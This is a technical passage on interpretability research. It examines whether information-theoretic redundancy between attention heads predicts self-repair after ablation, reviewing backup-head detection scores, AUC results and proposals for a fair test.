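Riedl and Rosas give a general reason to expect shared information to predict self-repair. They argue that redundant information makes a system robust because several signals contain it, while synergistic information is fragile because losing one source can destroy it. Mechanistic Validity's *A08 — Partial Information Decomposition*, part of an online guide to studying circuits, applies the idea to attention heads. It interprets high redundancy between two heads as a backup structure and says this directly predicts the Hydra effect.

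This holds for an ideal decoder, but the later layers of a trained model have fixed weights and may not be able to use the second copy. The prediction therefore depends on what training usually produces, and only measurements on trained models can determine whether it is correct.

Mechanistic Validity also suggests using PID to tell whether an ablation had no effect because another component carries the same information or because the ablated component is irrelevant. PID can't reliably do this. In the four wirings with identical recordings, A and B share 1 bit about the output even when the output ignores B.

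The guide includes no test of its prediction, and a test using its example settings would be hard to interpret. Its tool sorts each head's activations into eight equally filled bins, and the example command uses 40 prompts, or five per bin. If the logit margin is binned the same way, a head unrelated to the margin will appear to carry an average of about 1.07 bits of information about it, out of a possible 3. MMI would then give two unrelated heads roughly 1 bit of redundancy and 1.6 bits of synergy. The shuffling check described earlier would reveal this error.

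### Synergistic middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues provide the best evidence that redundancy is associated with robustness. They applied their measure of redundancy between heads' norms, described earlier, to several language models' responses to 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to requests for short stories.

The decomposition has 16 terms because each pair of heads provides two sources at one token and two targets at the next. Each term describes how the heads hold some information from one token to the next. For example, information that only one head holds can become information that both hold. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used only the terms for information that stays redundant or stays synergistic.

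They then averaged each term over all the pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads from lowest to highest on synergy and on redundancy, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. A head that ranks 100th for synergy and 20th for redundancy would score +80. In models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, the middle layers scored as the most synergistic and the early and late layers as the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

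Two experiments tested whether the ranking matters for behaviour:

- **Ablation.** They removed heads cumulatively, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the results with five random orders. Both the intact and the ablated model received the text that the intact model had written, so early mistakes couldn't compound. In all four models tested, removing synergistic heads first changed the next-token probabilities more than removing heads at random. (In the DeepSeek model, they removed feedforward experts instead of heads.)
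- **Noise.** They added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on competition mathematics. Accuracy fell most when they disturbed the most synergistic quarter, less for a random quarter, and least for the most redundant quarter.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained selected halves of the heads in a small mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half beat training a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and training the redundant half by about 5. Ordinary supervised training produced no significant differences. The ranking therefore seems to partly reflect how useful heads are, but a head's usefulness in training doesn't show whether another head can replace it.

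### What the perturbations leave open

The ranking mostly separates the middle layers from the rest, so the experiments largely compare layers. A random set of heads is spread across the whole model, whereas the most synergistic set is concentrated in the middle, where damage may be worse for reasons unrelated to synergy. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would help separate the effect of synergy from that of layer position.

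A head's score also doesn't identify its backups, because it averages over all the head's partners. A head can look redundant just because its synergy is low, since the score is a difference between two ranks. The norms discard what the heads write.

The small effect of disturbing redundant heads is weaker evidence for compensation than it seems. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disturbed the most redundant quarter of the heads at once, so any heads in that group that compensate for each other were disturbed together. Either components outside the group compensated, or the group mattered little for mathematics. Measuring interaction effects could help separate these explanations, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues didn't do so.

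Persistent synergy can also be high under MMI simply because each head's norm is stable and independent of the other's. Riedl and Rosas report that the analysis used MMI, although its methods section gives Williams and Beer's original measure. If two unrelated heads each have a norm that takes one of two values with equal probability and keeps that value from one token to the next, applying MMI throughout the decomposition gives them 0 bits of persistent redundancy and 2 bits of persistent synergy. The other 14 terms sum to zero.

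### When a model can skip a layer

Research on making models cheaper to run raises a similar question: if one layer's activations carry the same information as the next layer's, can the model skip the step between them? Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-It?*, studied this for models that process images and text. Let X be the activations before a layer, Y the activations after it, and Z the quantity to predict. They define two kinds of redundancy, each of which holds when its quantity is below a small threshold:

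informational: H(Y | X)

functional: E‖ E[Z | Y] − E[Z | X] ‖²

H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known, and E[Z | Y] is the best prediction of Z from Y (in the sense of the smallest average squared error). Hartman and colleagues prove that informational redundancy implies functional redundancy under certain conditions. If X has no further information about Z once Y is known, the length of Z never exceeds B, and the activations are discrete, then

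E‖ E[Z | Y] − E[Z | X] ‖² ≤ 2B² I(Z; Y | X) ≤ 2B² H(Y | X)

with information in natural units. If B is 1 and the remaining uncertainty is 0.01, for example, the average squared difference between the two best predictions is at most 0.02.

This doesn't justify skipping a layer, although it looks like the link from shared information to safe removal that the prediction needs. Each layer computes Y from X, so H(Y | X) is always 0 and every layer would be redundant by this criterion. Hartman and colleagues acknowledge that the informational definition isn't very meaningful for layer skipping and suggest it is more useful for comparing tokens.

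The functional definition also has a gap, because it compares the best possible predictions from X and from Y. If the model skips the layer, its later weights receive X, although they were trained on Y. The answer may be fully recoverable from X, but in a form that those weights can't use.

The conditions that Hartman and colleagues use in practice more directly limit how much skipping layers changes the later computation. Image tokens can enter the model late if their activations would have changed little in the skipped layers and would have had little effect on the text. They can leave early if they would barely influence the text through attention from then on. Across several models, the early and late layers changed image tokens the least, and skipping layers that met the conditions reduced performance only slightly.

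Removing an attention head deletes its output from the residual stream, even if another head carries identical information. Later layers therefore receive a different input unless another component compensates.

### Backups that recordings miss

A backup that does nothing until it is needed is the hardest case for the prediction. Suppose B outputs the same vector on every prompt in the intact model and writes the correct name only when A is missing. A constant has zero mutual information with any other variable. The redundancy R and B's unique information U_B cannot be negative, and they sum to I(T; B) = 0, so A and B have no redundancy about any target T, even though B can replace A perfectly.

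Gong and colleagues prove a related result about what scores from the intact model can detect. In their example, the model's logits are

logits = base + [ q + (1 − q) b ] w

where w is a fixed vector of logit changes. The variable q is 1 while the main components are present and 0 once they are removed, and b is the output of a backup. A bystander component, n, has no effect on the logits. Both b and n equal 1 in the intact model, and ablation sets them to 0.

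The expression in brackets is an OR gate with inputs q and b. With q = 1, the formula multiplies b by 0, so ablating b or changing it slightly has no effect. Ablating n or changing it slightly also has no effect. The two components have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so any score based only on these three must treat them alike. With q = 0, b supplies the whole of w, so removing b deletes w, while removing n still has no effect.

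This result, their Proposition 1, covers scores that assess one component at a time. By itself, it doesn't rule out scores based on how two components vary together, such as the correlation between a candidate and a name mover.

The common measures of PID redundancy use only each head's separate relationship with the target, so they are not scores of the second kind. Suppose a researcher ranks candidates by their MMI redundancy with one name mover, A. The redundancy of candidate B is min{ I(T; A), I(T; B) }, and I(T; A) is the same for every candidate. The ranking therefore depends only on how much information each candidate carries about the target by itself, with ties among any that carry at least as much as A. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure also uses only these separate relationships, so the proposition covers rankings from either measure.

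Statistics that use the joint distribution can also fail, for the same reason as with the four wirings. If a third component, N, copied the same input bit as A and B, and the output was A OR B, recordings couldn't distinguish B from N, even though only B can replace A.

These examples show that the prediction can fail, but not how often it fails in trained models. The known backups in GPT-2 small are partly active. Head 10.6, for example, already attends to the correct name and contributes a little to the margin, so recordings might still help find it.

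### Scoring heads by how much their effect grows

The ranking that Gong and colleagues used to find backups, described earlier, comes from a score called conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. For a set S of main components and a candidate head u, it is

score(u) = ℰ(effect of removing u once S is gone) − ℰ(effect of removing u in the intact model)

Here ℰ measures the size of an effect. For each prompt, the researcher records how much removing u changes the logit of every token. They calculate the variance of those changes, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and average the result over prompts. If all the logits move by the same amount, the variance is 0, as it should be, because the model's probabilities don't change.

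For example, suppose the intact model gives Mary a probability of 0.8 and John 0.2. Removing a head lowers Mary's logit by 1 and leaves John's unchanged, so the weighted variance is 0.16. If removing the head after the name movers are gone lowers Mary's logit by 2 and still leaves John's unchanged, the variance is 0.64, and the head's score is 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48.

Computing the score doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But the score doesn't measure the direction of an effect, so a head that becomes harmful can score as highly as one that becomes helpful. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a head compensates.

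The table shows how well different scores separate the eight known backups from the other 133 heads, excluding the three name movers. The figures come from version 3 of the paper, because the baselines differ between versions. The right-hand column compares only heads in the last three layers, where all eight backups are.

| Score | Removes the name movers? | AUC, all heads | AUC, last three layers |
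|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | No | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| Gradient-based estimate of that effect (AtP*) | No | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| Correlation with the name movers' norms | No | 0.93 | 0.776 |
| Attention to the correct name | No | 0.96 | 0.788 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Yes | 0.941 | 0.909 |
| Change in direct contribution to the margin | Yes | 0.971 | 0.887 |

Without subtracting the intact effect, ranking heads by their effect after the name movers are gone gives an AUC of only 0.758, because heads that were already important also rank highly. Even an AUC of 0.941 leaves errors near the top of the list, because other heads far outnumber backups. The eight highest-scoring heads include four of the backups, and the top 20 include six.

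Depth explains much of the success of some scores. Only 33 of the 141 candidate heads are in the last three layers. Ranking those 33 above the rest, with ties within each group, gives an AUC of 0.906 without measuring anything. The correlation score's AUC of 0.93 is barely better. Conditional co-ablation loses little when the comparison is limited to late layers, so its success doesn't depend much on depth.

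### Heads that vary with the name movers

Of these measures, the correlation score, which Gong and colleagues call co-activation, comes closest to testing whether shared information predicts backups. It is the average absolute correlation between the norm of a head's output and the output norms of the three name movers, all recorded in the intact model. For Gaussian variables, a stronger correlation in either direction means more mutual information, so co-activation roughly measures how much information the heads share. However, it doesn't measure information about a particular target, and it ignores the content of the heads' outputs. Xu's grouping method used attention weights instead.

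Within the last three layers, co-activation's AUC of 0.776 is better than chance and better than the 0.691 from ablating heads individually. So shared activity seems to help predict which heads are backups, beyond what their depth predicts. But this result comes from one circuit with eight backups, and measuring attention to the correct name works about as well.

The labels could also favour some scores, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing anything. They found five heads that attend to the correct name, have weights that copy names, and contribute little to the margin in the intact model. Three of the five were known backups. After the name movers were removed, freezing these five heads at their intact outputs lowered the margin by 0.514, compared with 0.134 for control heads from the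 same layers with similar single-ablation effects.

That is good evidence that measurements on an intact model can predict self-repair. But the heads were selected by where they attend, what their weights copy and how little they currently contribute. PID redundancy measures none of these directly. It could be equally high for a backup, a name mover and a head that suppresses the name.

### Do the selected heads act like backups?

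Gong and colleagues tested the eight heads ranked highest by each of several scores. They froze these heads after removing the name movers, as described earlier, to see how much of the repair disappeared. They also removed the heads together with the name movers and compared the resulting model with one that had lost the name movers and the known backups. The last column gives the average absolute difference between the two models' logit margins.

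| Heads chosen by | Known backups among the eight | Margin lost when frozen | Distance from the model without backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known labels | 8 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.97 | 1.79 |
| Random choice | 0.25 on average | 0.27 | 1.24 |

Gong and colleagues conclude that co-activation matches the backups' causal role poorly. This is true for the labelled group, since removing the heads that co-activation selects leaves the model further from the comparison than removing random heads does. But the freezing result suggests that co-activation is good at finding whichever heads carry out the repair. The model recovered about 2.2 logits after losing the name movers, and it lost 1.97 when co-activation's eight heads were frozen.

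Negative name movers could explain both results. They attend to the same name as the name movers, so their norms probably vary together, and co-activation may have selected them. As with the suppressor in the earlier freezing example, freezing such a head would lower the margin, but removing it would raise the margin and take the model further from one without backups. If this guess is right, some of the heads selected by co-activation repair the margin by suppressing less, which isn't causal redundancy.

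The distance test is also less favourable to conditional co-ablation than it looks. The margin is 2.29 after removing only the name movers and 1.27 after also removing the known backups. Removing only the name movers would therefore give an average distance of at least 1.02, so conditional co-ablation's distance of 0.99 is hardly an improvement. Its advantage is clearer in the output probabilities, whose KL divergence from those of the model without backups was 0.17 for conditional co-ablation and 0.47 for both co-activation and random choice.

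### Completing the circuit

If a circuit leaves out the backups, removing the name movers should lower its margin too much or too little. To measure this, Gong and colleagues kept only the heads in a circuit, mean-ablated all the others, and recorded how much the margin fell when they also removed the name movers. They compared this drop with the drop in the full model. For a complete circuit, the gap between the two drops would be 0.

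| Circuit | Gap from the full model |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.474 |
| With the known backups | 0.300 |
| With the top 8 by conditional co-ablation | 0.236 |
| With the top 8 by co-activation | 0.403 |
| With the top 8 by effect after the name movers' removal | 0.181 |
| With 8 random heads | 0.499 |

Adding the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation halves the gap, but adding the heads with the largest effects after the name movers are removed shrinks it the most. That group contains only one known backup, and freezing it lowers the margin by just 0.03. A circuit can therefore match the size of the full model's response without containing the heads that produce it.

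Gong and colleagues also applied the score to eight models outside the GPT-2 family, using a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of random tokens. They removed four induction heads plus ten more heads chosen using each score, then divided the damage by the damage from removing the same four plus ten random heads. Averaged over model families, the ratio was 6.7 for conditional co-ablation, 6.9 for AtP* and 2.6 for co-activation. Much of the 6.7 comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which had a ratio of 22.5.

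These ratios show that the heads identified by the scores matter for repeating a sequence, but only freezing could show whether those heads had responded to the loss.

### A direct comparison of redundancy and repair

None of these works calculates PID redundancy between heads and compares it with measured self-repair. Gong and colleagues come closest to a suitable design, although they test conditional co-ablation instead of PID. They removed one group of heads at a time (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate token heads) and tested each removal with three prompt templates, giving 12 cases. In each case, they scored the remaining heads on one set of prompts and measured repair on another. They measured a head's repair by how much further the margin fell when they froze that head. For the induction and duplicate token groups, they used the model's performance at continuing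 repeated tokens instead of the margin.

The rank correlation between the score and this repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123 (95 percent interval 0.047 to 0.201). The average was 0.204 for name movers, 0.193 for induction heads, 0.066 for S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for duplicate token heads. Even a score that uses ablation therefore predicts the repair of individual heads only weakly, so PID would need only a weak correlation to match it.

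The figure is low partly because most heads can't respond. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, and removing them can't affect any head in layers 0 to 9. Only 23 of the other 141 heads come late enough to respond, so the remaining 118 have a repair of exactly 0. If all 141 are included, even a perfect ranking can't have a correlation above about 0.64 unless it also ties those 118 heads. A fair test should leave out heads that can't respond and compare heads within the same layer, since otherwise a score could correlate with repair just by favouring late layers.

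A test of whether shared information predicts self-repair should measure both on the same kind of prompts and for the same target. For indirect object identification, a researcher could measure each head's information about the correct name, using sentences with balanced names in random order, and then measure repair of the logit margin on new sentences of the same kind. If redundancy were measured from norms on general text and repair on this one task, a weak correlation would be little evidence against the prediction.

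How to summarise a head's output also needs testing. A researcher could compare the norm, the head's direct contribution to the margin, and an estimate based on the full vector, then choose between them on one group of circuits and test the choice on another. Each estimate should also be close to 0 on shuffled data.

PID should be tested on whether it predicts repair better than simpler measurements from the same recordings, such as the head's layer, its norm, its attention to the correct name and its correlation with the name movers' norms. The most important baseline is the head's own information about the target, I(T; B). MMI redundancy with a single name mover can't rank heads better than I(T; B) does, for the reason given above, so the test needs at least one measure that depends on how the two heads vary together.

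Freezing measures all self-repair, including repair that comes from weaker suppression. To test for causal redundancy, the researcher should also check that the head contributes positively to the margin after the ablation, and repeat the measurement with the normalisation divisors fixed. Freezing groups of heads as well as individual ones would catch cases where a third head makes up for the frozen one.

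The test would need many circuits. The heads in one circuit all respond to the same removal, so 23 heads provide far less evidence than 23 separate circuits would. Gong and colleagues allow for this by treating the four groups of removed heads as the main units when calculating their interval, but four is a small sample. Researchers could use redundancy to shortlist heads for ablation if it still predicted repair within layers and outperformed the baselines in circuits not used to choose the measure.
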